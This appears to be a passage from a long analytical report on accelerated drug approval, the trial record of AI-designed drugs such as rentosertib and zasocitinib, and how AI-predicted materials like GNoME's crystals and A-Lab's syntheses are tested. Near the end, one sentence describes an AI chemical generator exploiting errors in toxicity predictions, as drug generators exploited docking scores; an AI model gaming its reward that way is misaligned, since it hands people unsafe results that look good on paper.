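A drug can fall out of use without leaving the market. Hwang and colleagues studied four cancer indications that lost accelerated approval after failed trials. As with bevacizumab, doctors could still prescribe the drugs, which remained on sale for other diseases. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, gives figures for three of the four:

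| Drug and disease | Change in monthly use before the failed trial or a safety warning became public | Change after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Idelalisib, follicular lymphoma | +52 per million patients | −63 per million |
| Romidepsin, T-cell lymphoma | +86 per million | −344 per million |
| Atezolizumab, breast cancer | +16 per million | −28 per million |

Hwang's team concluded that use of the drugs "responded quickly to cautionary signals" and fell after the failed trials. That matters because formal withdrawal took between one and 47 months. But the falls in the table are measured from withdrawal, so we can't use them to separate the effect of the bad results from that of removal. Insurers may also have stopped paying for the drugs. The estimates are imprecise, especially for romidepsin (95% confidence interval −611 to −77), and cover only patients with commercial insurance.

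In Parikh's prescribing figures, doctors seem to respond strongly to approval and to failure but hardly at all to confirmation, which suggests that they prescribe an unverified drug much as they would a proven one. Kaltenboeck and colleagues heard that patients often don't know their drug has accelerated approval, and that doctors often know little about its status either.

Publishing a bad result can therefore reduce prescribing even when a drug stays on the market, at least among cancer specialists who follow trials and have other drugs to offer. The effect is probably smaller where there are no good alternatives. Many parents of boys with Duchenne still wanted Elevidys after its trial missed the main goal. And there is no result to publish until somebody finishes the trial, so publication can't help with a drug like pralatrexate.

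### Price, expiry dates and independent trials

Some proposals would make an unverified drug less profitable. The commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, among others, has suggested that makers pay rebates until the follow-up trial is finished. Another proposal would hold the price near the cost of production until then.

Even a moderate discount could greatly change a company's incentives. If the company in the earlier example could charge only half price until conversion, it would be risking 11.5 points of revenue to reach 24. Finishing the trial would then pay if its chance of success were above 48%, compared with 96% at full price.

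Companies could raise list prices to make up for the rebates. Small companies say they need full early revenue to pay for the trial. A company that ran its trial honestly and found no benefit would also earn less than it does now, though that seems fair to the insurers who paid for the drug.

Refunds are an alternative. When bluebird bio launched a gene therapy for the blood disease beta thalassaemia, it proposed five yearly payments totalling $2.1 million. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review judged this good value if the company repaid 80% of the price for patients who still needed transfusions. But insurers have to track patients for years, who often change doctors and insurers in that time, and a bankrupt company can't repay anyone. One insurer, Independence Blue Cross, instead said it would not cover drugs with accelerated approval for their first 18 months. This avoids paying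 for drugs that fail, but patients also lose early access to drugs that work.

An expiry date would end an approval automatically unless the maker produced its evidence in time. It would limit how long failed drugs stay on sale, which is a large part of their harm under the release rule. But slow trials sometimes succeed. For cancer drugs with no trial under way at approval, the median time to verify a benefit was 5.5 years, according to Precision Medicine Online, so a strict five-year limit would have removed many drugs before their benefit was verified. Companies would presumably move faster under such a limit, but a very rare disease may have too few patients for a faster trial.

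European regulators allow for this by letting makers apply to renew an early approval before it expires. But renewals need reviewers, and industry fees already pay about 80% of FDA reviewers' salaries. Critics say this gives companies too much influence, and the alternative is more money from taxpayers. Kaltenboeck and colleagues suggest concentrating reviews on the most uncertain groups of drugs. They would also consider making the FDA begin withdrawal whenever a maker misses its deadline without an acceptable reason.

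A public body could instead run the confirmatory trial, as one federal institute did for the first HIV drugs and another did in CAST. The company, which profits from delay, would then no longer control the timetable. Taxpayers would bear the cost unless Congress charged makers a fee, which small companies would struggle to pay. The cost might be manageable, since even if each of the 35 late applications had needed a new $100 million trial, the total would have been $3.5 billion, about a fifth of what Medicare and Medicaid spent on those drugs in four years. But a public body would find it no easier to recruit patients who could already get the drug from their doctors, so it too would need to start the trial before approval.

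## How AI-designed drugs have fared in human trials

If AI-designed drugs worked more often than other drugs, regulators would have some reason to require less testing, because releasing drugs early is safer when more of them work. Human trials are the only direct evidence of whether they do. So far, the trials suggest that AI helps companies make drugs that people can tolerate, but not that those drugs are more likely to help patients.

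### What counts as AI-designed

A company can use AI to choose a drug's *target*, usually a protein that the drug should act on. It can also use AI to design the molecule, or to predict how the molecule will behave in the body, which helps in choosing a dose. AIAIAI.FYI points out that there is no agreed standard for how much of this AI must do before a drug counts as AI-discovered. It matters which of these steps used AI, because even a well-designed molecule won't help patients if it acts on the wrong protein.

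Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, may become the first drug described as AI-designed to win FDA approval. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by using machine learning and physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The Japanese drug company Takeda is now developing it. In an interview with PharmaVoice, Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, declined to call the compound, which the company had identified in 2020, the "first AI-approved drug".

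In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Patients can see this benefit, so researchers don't have to infer it from a blood test. But researchers already knew the target, a protein called TYK2, and another drug that blocks it, deucravacitinib, reached the US market in 2022. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help chemists find a molecule, but much weaker evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease.

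### The success rates

Most reviews rely on a single 2024 analysis by Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they counted small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines that AI had discovered. They also counted older drugs for which AI had found a new use, and drugs aimed at targets AI had found.

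| | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Success rate | 95% confidence interval | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | About 40% |

*Redefining drug discovery* gives the historical phase 1 range, and the intervals are calculated from the counts. The phase 2 interval is so wide that AI-discovered drugs could be less than a third as likely to succeed as other drugs, or nearly twice as likely.

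The phase 1 advantage is also less certain than it looks. The FDA's figure for all drugs moving on from phase 1, about 70%, lies inside the interval for the AI-discovered drugs. The definition of "AI-discovered" may also raise the success rate, since it includes older drugs with new uses, which have often already passed safety tests in people. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies apply the label unevenly and that much of the outcome data came from their own announcements. Companies are more likely to announce successes than drugs they have dropped.

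The analysis came from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sells advice to drug companies. Jayanth, who co-wrote it, writes in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* on BCG's website that there is reason to believe AI could also improve results in phases 2 and 3. The ten phase 2 results neither show this nor rule it out.

Later work has not changed the picture much. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that AI-discovered drugs progress through trials at rates similar to those of other drugs. Insilico Medicine, one of the best-known AI drug companies, acknowledged in 2025 that such drugs had failed in phase 2 about as often as others, though the company would gain from the opposite conclusion. In October 2026, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* still treated the BCG analysis as the most informative available.

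### Why a better molecule may not be a better medicine

Phase 1 trials mostly test whether the body absorbs a molecule, how long it stays in the blood and whether it is poisonous. AI models can learn to predict these properties because chemistry follows fairly firm rules and chemists have recorded many results.

Phase 2 tests whether acting on the drug's target changes the disease. That depends on human biology, which researchers only partly understand and have much less data on. Santoro (2026) argues in a ProMarket opinion article that drugs fail because either the molecule or the biological hypothesis behind it is wrong, and that AI has largely solved the first problem while "barely touching the second".

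Suppose 100 ordinary drugs enter phase 1, 50 pass, and 40% of those pass phase 2. Then 20 reach phase 3. If 88 of 100 AI-designed drugs pass phase 1 and the phase 2 rate is the same, about 35 reach phase 3. That should eventually produce more medicines. But each of the 35 is no more likely to work than each of the 20, so a regulator has no more reason to let the AI-designed drugs skip phase 3.

Santoro reports a similar estimate from BCG, that a drug's chance of reaching the market rises from 5–10% to 9–18% if AI-designed drugs do as well in phase 3 as other drugs have. The whole improvement comes in phase 1, the cheapest stage, where an average trial costs about $4 million, compared with $13 million for phase 2 and $20 million or often far more for phase 3. In the example above, the industry would have to spend roughly $500 million on 38 extra phase 2 trials. Pearlman reports that Bruce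 Booth, a biotech investor who believes in AI drug discovery, still expects an "abundance" of drugs to worsen the industry's productivity problems.

The good phase 1 results may also come partly from choosing easier projects. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, note that most AI programmes work on well-established biology and on types of molecule that are less likely to cause safety problems. Well-established targets ought to help in phase 2 as well, so the ordinary phase 2 success rate is slightly disappointing, though ten drugs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

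AI might still become good at choosing targets. Rentosertib, the most advanced drug whose target came from AI, is a better test of that than zasocitinib.

### Rentosertib

In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Patients live an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a statement from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the rentosertib trial. *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* lists three approved drugs (nintedanib, pirfenidone and nerandomilast), which only slow the disease. Several other drugs have failed in late-stage trials over the past decade.

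Insilico used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. Its software, PandaOmics, combined biological data with the text of scientific papers and grants, and ranked an enzyme called TNIK as the best target. Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, but one of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked it to fibrosis. A generative AI system then proposed molecules to fit the enzyme. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that a molecule had to form hydrogen bonds with a part of TNIK called the hinge and fill a deep pocket in the enzyme.

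Insilico took about 18 months to get from choosing a target to a molecule ready for safety tests, at a reported cost of $2.6 million. Santoro puts the usual time at four to six years. *Computer-aided drug discovery* reports that every AI-assisted drug to reach human trials has also needed extensive medicinal chemistry and laboratory testing. Insilico's drug, rentosertib, reduced scarring in animals, and *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that 78 healthy volunteers tolerated it in a phase 1 trial.

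The phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2, enrolled 71 patients in China from June 2023. The investigators randomised them to placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting what. About half the patients were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, for which AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives these results:

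| | Placebo | 30 mg once a day | 30 mg twice a day | 60 mg once a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Patients with any adverse event | 71% | 72% | 83% | 83% |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). It fell by 20.3 millilitres in patients on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). Existing drugs only slow the loss of lung capacity, so a drug that restored some of it would be a major advance.

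However, the comparison is based on only 35 people. The difference between the two groups is about 119 millilitres, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a 95% range of about −10 to 250, so the difference could be due to chance. Breathing tests are also noisy, and two patients' readings changed by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of treatment. One was in the placebo group, where an error of that size in one patient would move the average by 35 millilitres. Insilico repeated the analysis without these two patients.

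Serious adverse events were also most common at the dose with the encouraging lung result, affecting 7 of 18 patients compared with 3 of 17 on placebo. That difference could be due to chance too, but it is hard to reconcile with Insilico's description of the rate as low in every group. Seven patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity, and four of them were also taking nintedanib. Many future patients would presumably want to take both drugs, so larger trials need to test whether the combination raises the risk of liver toxicity. The adverse events went away when patients stopped taking rentosertib.

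Patients' reports of their quality of life were "largely inconclusive", though scores for coughing improved on the highest single dose. The researchers called for longer trials with more patients, from more countries. Insilico's separate phase 2a trial in the United States, planned for 60 patients, was still enrolling when the company published the Chinese results in June 2025.

### From blood proteins to lungs to survival

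In September 2026, Insilico published a new analysis of the same trial using six *ageing clocks* built by different groups. An ageing clock is a statistical model that estimates a person's age from biological measurements, in this case blood proteins. According to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*, 42 of the 71 patients had agreed to give blood for this purpose. The researchers measured 2,841 proteins and used data from 55,319 people in the UK Biobank health study for comparison. All six clocks gave lower age estimates for the patients on rentosertib than for those on placebo.

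The effect was largest in patients taking 30 mg twice a day. After four weeks, they measured 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected on the clocks that estimate age in years. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, talked about what a drug could do if it added three years to everyone's life.

The finding does not show that rentosertib slows ageing, because pulmonary fibrosis causes inflammation that changes the proteins in the blood. A drug that helped the lungs could therefore lower the ages the clocks estimate without affecting the rest of the body. The researchers say they cannot yet tell these explanations apart. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, found the agreement between the six clocks more convincing than the size of the effect. That agreement makes it less likely that one badly built clock produced the result. But all six used blood from the same 42 patients, so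 the same chance difference between the groups, or the same improvement in the lungs, could have skewed all six results.

Insilico also used ageing clocks to look for a target, and it became interested in TNIK partly because the gene predicted age well. Those clocks relied on other kinds of data, so the evidence is not entirely circular. Still, a company that picks a target because it is linked to one set of age measures should expect its drug to do better than average on others, whether or not the drug extends life.

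The biggest change on the clocks and the biggest gain in lung capacity occurred in different groups, even though both took 60 mg a day in total. Either result could be partly noise, or the timing of the doses could matter. A regulator who approved rentosertib for its effect on the clocks might therefore choose a different dose from one who looked at the lungs. (No regulator currently accepts such a clock as evidence for approval.)

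Lung capacity is much closer to what patients care about, but measuring it still can't show whether they will live longer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had received a dose in a phase 3 trial. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take rentosertib or placebo for a year. The trial should show far more about lung capacity and side effects than 12 weeks of data from 35 patients could.

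Even this trial will probably be too small to show whether rentosertib helps patients live longer. If its patients survived three and a half years on average, about 80 of the 320 would die within the year, and perhaps fewer, since trial patients are often healthier than average. With so few deaths, the trial could reliably detect a survival benefit only if the drug cut the death rate by roughly half. Detecting a cut of one fifth would take a trial with about 630 deaths.

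### Candidates that failed

Rentosertib gets more attention than the drugs that companies have dropped:

| Drug and developer | Intended use | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181, Exscientia | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Dropped after phase 1, despite a good safety record |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Missed its efficacy goals in 2023 |
| REC-994, Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Dropped in 2025 after early signs of benefit did not last |
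| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | Acute myeloid leukaemia | Halted in 2025 after two deaths linked to treatment |
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) | Never got past an early trial |

*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes Verge's VRG50635 as one of the field's high-profile setbacks. AI had identified the drug as a candidate for treating ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. ALS has few good treatments, so people might want to relax the rules for drugs like this one. Patients given VRG50635 based on that prediction would have received a drug that its developer could not take beyond early testing.

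REC-994 is a closer parallel to accelerated approval because its early results looked promising. Santoro writes that Recursion ended the programme when the sign of efficacy did not last, and *AI in Drug Discovery* also attributes the setback to limited efficacy. If the FDA had approved REC-994 on the early results, patients might have been taking it when the later ones arrived, and the agency would have had to withdraw it.

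BEN-2293 also failed for lack of efficacy. Exscientia dropped another drug, which blocked the A2A receptor, after a competitor's results suggested that such drugs had little effect. That drug's problem may therefore have been its target, and a better molecule would not have fixed that. These cases fit the idea that AI has improved the chemistry more than the choice of what to treat and how.

SGR-2921 fits this pattern less well because it failed on safety. It also shows how loose use of the label "AI drug" can distort the record. Its developer, Schrödinger, is best known for physics-based simulation, the same general approach that Nimbus used for zasocitinib. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to the drug industry, lists SGR-2921 among AI's failures. If SGR-2921 doesn't count as an AI drug, there is less reason to count zasocitinib as an AI success.

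DSP-1181 is the hardest to classify. IntuitionLabs calls it the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020, and says its developers quietly abandoned it two years later. Companies drop drugs for many reasons, including competition and cost, so the decision doesn't prove the drug was useless. But a drug can pass its phase 1 safety trial and still go no further, so success rates depend on whether researchers count such drugs as successes or failures.

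### Results due next

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last updated its tracker, on November 18, 2026. Three candidates with some claim to the label have reached phase 3 or gone beyond it:

| Drug | Condition | AI's role | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped to find the molecule, for a known target | FDA decision in early 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Phase 3 results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
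| Rentosertib | Pulmonary fibrosis | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 results around October 2029 |

GB-0895, an antibody from Generate Biomedicines, blocks the protein TSLP. The company says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months. It plans to test the drug in two trials of 786 people each.

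Santoro expected the first real evidence on whether AI-designed drugs work to arrive by the end of 2026. Zasocitinib has provided some, but rentosertib, the drug whose target came from AI, will not have phase 3 results for almost three years. The investigator quoted by AIAIAI.FYI expects it to be approved three to four years after phase 3 starts, if all goes well.

### How much better AI would have to do

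The earlier rule for releasing drugs early required a 23% chance that a drug works if failed drugs stay on the market for 3.8 years, and a 45% chance if they stay for ten. Both thresholds assumed that a failed drug does a quarter as much harm each year as a working drug does good. According to the FDA, 25% to 30% of drugs that pass phase 2 also pass phase 3. Drugs developed without AI therefore already meet the 23% threshold, so AI would change the decision only if it raised the chance of success to 45%.

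A simple model shows what that would take. Suppose phase 2 passes 75% of the drugs that work and 27% of those that don't, and that 12% of the drugs entering it work. About 33% of drugs then pass phase 2, and 27% of those that pass really work, which matches the FDA's figures for drugs in general. If AI brings better drugs into the same kind of trial, both numbers rise:

| Drugs entering phase 2 that work | Drugs that pass phase 2 | Passing drugs that work |
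|---|---|---|
| 12% | 33% | 27% |
| 23% | 38% | 45% |
| 50% | 51% | 74% |

In this model a phase 2 success rate of 38% would be enough, and AI-discovered drugs have reached 40%. But that figure comes from only ten drugs, and reliably distinguishing 38% from the FDA's historical rate of 33% would take about 700. The BCG analysis used a higher historical rate, about 40%, and by that standard AI-discovered drugs have shown no improvement. If the true success rate were 51%, about 55 drugs with phase 2 results would usually be enough to distinguish it from 33%.

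Companies could also raise the success rate by running easier trials. If 12% of their drugs worked, as before, but their phase 2 trials passed 40% of the useless ones, 44% of all drugs would pass. Only 20% of those would work, a smaller share than among ordinary drugs that pass. A high phase 2 success rate supports less testing only if the trials were at least as demanding as other companies'.

Phase 3 results would be more convincing because they show directly how many of the drugs that passed phase 2 succeed in further testing. If 20 AI-designed drugs completed phase 3, at least 14 would have to succeed for the 95% confidence interval for the success rate to lie wholly above 45%. Only zasocitinib has finished phase 3 so far, and the company that discovered it doesn't want to call it an AI drug.

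## Testing materials proposed by AI

No single agency approves new materials the way the FDA approves drugs. A proposed battery material or alloy goes through a series of checks, mostly run by chemists and engineers, and nearly every check substitutes a quick measurement for a slow one.

| Quick measure | What it stands in for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computed energy of a perfect crystal | Whether anyone can make it | Heat and slow reactions may produce something else |
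| X-ray pattern of a powder | Which compound the chemists made | Different compounds can have nearly the same pattern |
| A property of a small sample, such as conductivity | Performance in a working device | The device may fail for another reason |
| Hours under extreme heat or load | Years of ordinary service | A slower kind of damage may not have time to appear |
| Toxicity of similar chemicals | Harm to people and wildlife | The new chemical may behave differently |

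AI has sped up the first check far more than the others. According to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), predictions now outpace synthesis by orders of magnitude, and automated laboratories have not considerably changed the overall rate of discovery. Materials science therefore already has the kind of testing queue that drug regulators may face.

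### GNoME's stable crystals

In November 2023, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) reported that Google DeepMind's AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones.

Here, a crystal counts as "stable" if no other known compound, or mixture of compounds, with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Chemists call the boundary formed by these lowest-energy compounds the *convex hull*. A crystal can drop off the hull when someone finds a lower-energy alternative, and GNoME displaced at least 5,000 crystals that older databases had listed as stable.

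*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how GNoME generated more than a billion candidates, largely by altering known crystals, and used a neural network to estimate their energies. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation then checked the most promising candidates, and its results helped train the network for the next round. By the end, the calculation confirmed more than 80% of the network's picks as stable, up from less than 6% at the start. That figure measures how well the network predicted the calculation's results, since the test did not involve making the crystals.

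The best laboratory evidence was that 736 of the predicted structures matched crystals that chemists had made independently. GNoME can evidently find real crystals, but the matches don't give a success rate. Chemists mostly publish the compounds they succeed in making, so nobody knows how many other GNoME crystals they tried and failed to make.

*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 entries in the database contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. Another 23,500 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these entries make up about 11% of the database.

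Cheetham and Seshadri's main objection concerned how the atoms are arranged. GNoME's calculations give every atom a fixed position and describe the crystal at absolute zero. In a hot furnace, metals as similar as terbium and samarium usually mix at random over the same positions. A predicted crystal that puts them in separate positions may therefore be a known compound in which the two metals are mixed. They picked ten entries at random and found a known counterpart for each, usually a more symmetrical one.

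DeepMind told 404 Media, for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, that it stood by all the paper's claims.

Later work supports parts of both positions. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 published GNoME entries with compounds that experimenters had reported since 1980. Only 3.6% of the entries used a set of elements found in any of those compounds, but 77% had a familiar ratio of atoms. GNoME's crystals are therefore mostly new combinations of elements in familiar proportions, and they are new materials only if the elements occupy the positions GNoME predicted.

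*Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) tested this by computing what happens when similar atoms swap places. In 18 of 23 GNoME entries, the swaps required so little energy that the arrangements were interchangeable below room temperature. This was not true of any of the ten experimentally known crystals it tested. The paper selected GNoME entries that already looked suspicious, so the 18 in 23 rate can't be applied to the whole database.

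### A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

On the day of the GNoME announcement, a team in Berkeley, California, described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making predicted compounds. The team initially reported that A-Lab had attempted 58 new compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database, and the team had cross-checked them against DeepMind's predictions.

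*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab, where models trained on published recipes choose the ingredients and temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them, grind up the product and record how it scatters X-rays. Software then estimates how much of the sample is the target compound. If the estimate is less than half, another program suggests different ingredients.

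Several compounds may share the same X-ray pattern. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed A-Lab's patterns in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that it had made no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with their metals mixed together, which the software had misidentified as the ordered versions predicted by the database. They also objected that A-Lab had looked for evidence of its target without properly testing whether known compounds would explain the pattern equally well. A single-arm drug trial has a similar weakness because it has no control group.

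*Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* later showed that such a comparison can take only a few seconds. Its automatic search found close matches in the standard database of known crystals for all 43 compounds the team had claimed by then, including two made with human help. Two of the 43 were already in the database with the same composition.

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, leaving four inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected result is 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%.

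In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues withdraw the claim of novelty but defend most of the identifications. The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful even if the metals are partly mixed, while Leeman and colleagues would often call the result a known compound. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review published in February 2026, still repeated the original figures of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

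Only 30% of A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their target. Of the 17 compounds it could not make, 11 failed because the reactions were too slow, and the team made two of those by regrinding the powder and heating it to a higher temperature. Errors in the computed energies probably explain three others. The predicted energies were not clearly linked to which targets succeeded. That may be partly because the team attempted only compounds predicted to be stable or nearly so, which left little variation for the energies to explain.

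### What laboratories could make in 2026

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026) tested 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or close to it. The researchers melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. Eight compounds formed in a predicted structure or a close alternative, but chemists had already reported three of the eight. The researchers counted three new materials by a strict standard, which requires the predicted structure and a composition nobody had reported before. Another ten attempts produced a version with the atoms mixed up, though for three of these the X-rays could not rule out the predicted arrangement. Eleven separated into several compounds.

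Part of the problem is that the databases conflict. Of the 31 compounds listed in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

Di Gianluca and colleagues found that three computer checks separated the successes from the failures. The compound had to be

- below the convex hull in one particular database;
- unlikely to have mixed-up atoms, according to a model that looks only at its formula; and
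- able to keep its shape when its atoms vibrate.

Eleven compounds passed all three checks. Eight of those formed, and none of the other 23 did. The checks cost almost nothing, so they look like a good way to choose what to make first. But the researchers found the pattern after seeing the results, and with only 11 compounds passing, the true success rate could be anywhere from 39% to 94%. The checks still need to be tried on a new list of compounds.

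Di Gianluca and colleagues review earlier tests that had very different results. One group made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted, all from a family that chemists understand well. Another group attempted 15 and made none. A single success rate for "materials predicted by computer" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers chose the materials.

General-purpose AI models also struggle to get from prediction to synthesis. *Material Discovery Bench*, which the start-up Discovered Materials published as its own test, asked seven models for electrical insulators that conduct heat well enough to cool stacked computer chips. The models found an average of 1.3 to 4.0 new materials per run, judged by calculation. Only one of all these materials had a plausible route to synthesis.

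Making a compound doesn't show that it is useful, either. Merchant and colleagues found 528 promising lithium conductors for batteries among GNoME's crystals, but only by computer screening. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a successor to A-Lab that handles air-sensitive powders and measures their electrical behaviour, with some human help. Even measured conductivity is only a surrogate for battery performance, because a good battery also has to survive years of charging.

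Some properties are much easier to check. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a robotic system that made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals and measured their brightness and colour purity directly, so it could use those measurements to improve its recipes. For a bridge or a turbine, the important property is how long the material lasts, and a robot cannot directly observe thirty years of service in a week-long experiment.

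### Accelerated ageing as a surrogate endpoint

To estimate a material's service life sooner, engineers test it under harsher conditions than it would face in normal use. They heat a sample, load it or soak it until it fails, then calculate how long it would have lasted normally. The test result is a surrogate for service life, and the calculation depends on assumptions about how heat or load speeds up the damage.

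A metal part under steady load at high temperature slowly stretches and eventually breaks, a process called *creep*. For samples under the same load, engineers often use the Larson–Miller parameter:

P = T(C + log t)

T is the temperature in kelvin, t is the time to failure in hours, the logarithm is to base 10, and C is a constant for the material, often about 20. The method assumes that P at failure is the same at every temperature, so a short test at high temperature can predict how long the material will last at a lower one.

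Suppose a sample breaks after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at 973 K (700°C). With C = 20, P is 973 × (20 + 3), or 22,379. To predict the sample's life at 873 K (600°C), divide 22,379 by 873 to get 25.63, then subtract 20. The result, 5.63, is the logarithm of the predicted life in hours, which is about 430,000 hours, or 49 years.

But if C is 17, the predicted life from the same test is only about 195,000 hours, or 22 years. A test at an intermediate temperature, 923 K, could help show which value is right, because the sample should last about two years if C is 20 and 17 months if C is 17. The engineer would have to wait for this longer test to remove much of the uncertainty.

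A better value of C won't help if something other than creep breaks the part at the lower temperature. Imagine that the alloy also slowly turns brittle, which takes 10,000 hours at 973 K and 50,000 hours at 873 K. In the hot test, creep breaks the sample after 1,000 hours, long before any brittleness appears. In service, brittleness breaks the part after 50,000 hours, less than an eighth of the predicted life. Repeating the hot test would measure creep more precisely but wouldn't reveal the brittleness.

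This has happened with real materials. Some high-chromium steels for power stations get their strength from fine particles, which slowly dissolve as a coarser compound grows in their place. The change can take tens of thousands of hours, so shorter tests overestimated how strong the steels would remain. In the early 2010s, manufacturers fitted many solar panels with a plastic backing that had passed the standard tests for heat, damp and ultraviolet light. The backing began to crack within about five years outdoors. The tests had mostly applied these stresses separately, and laboratories later reproduced the cracks by combining them.

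Engineers limit how far they extrapolate from tests when failure would be dangerous. For parts in high-temperature nuclear reactors, a common limit is three to five times the length of the longest tests. A design life of 100,000 hours then needs tests lasting roughly two to four years. The 430-fold extrapolation in the example would far exceed that limit. Alloy 617, a nickel alloy, won approval under the US engineering code for such reactors in 2019 after a 12-year programme, and was the first new material approved for them under the code in about 30 years.

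### How the United States reviews new chemicals

A durable material can still poison people. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews most new industrial chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Other laws cover drugs and pesticides, and companies can make small quantities of a new chemical for research without a review.

A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts commercial production of a new chemical. The notice must describe the chemical, its intended uses and the expected exposure of workers, and include any test results the company has. But the law doesn't require the company to do a standard set of toxicity tests first. In 2005, Congress's audit office reported that about 15% of these notices contained health or safety test data.

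EPA scientists fill the gaps with predictions. They look for tested chemicals with a similar structure, use computer models to estimate toxicity, and combine the result with an estimate of how much of the chemical will reach people and rivers. Since a 2016 reform, production cannot begin until the agency decides whether the chemical is likely to be safe. The agency can ban the chemical, ask for tests, or set conditions such as protective equipment and limits on releases.

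When production starts, the EPA adds the chemical to a national inventory. Other companies can then usually make it without a new review. Unless the agency has set conditions, nobody has to check whether the prediction of low toxicity was right. The arrangement is therefore closer to regular drug approval on a surrogate endpoint than to accelerated approval.

Toxicity predictions work best for chemicals that resemble ones already tested. An AI system that searches for unusual structures will tend to produce chemicals for which the predictions are less reliable. If its designers also reward it for low predicted toxicity, it may produce chemicals whose toxicity the models underestimate, much as drug generators have exploited errors in docking scores.

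Companies mostly complain that the review is slow. The audit office found in 2023 that the EPA typically finished less than 10% of reviews within 90 days. In September 2025, the EPA said it would give priority to new chemicals for data centres, which moves some applications up the queue without adding reviewers or evidence.

### Breaking samples and recalling buildings

Materials are easier to test than drugs. An engineer can break a thousand samples without anyone's consent, keep untreated samples for comparison, and continue each test until every sample has failed. Unlike drug trials, these tests don't become harder to run when the product is sold early.

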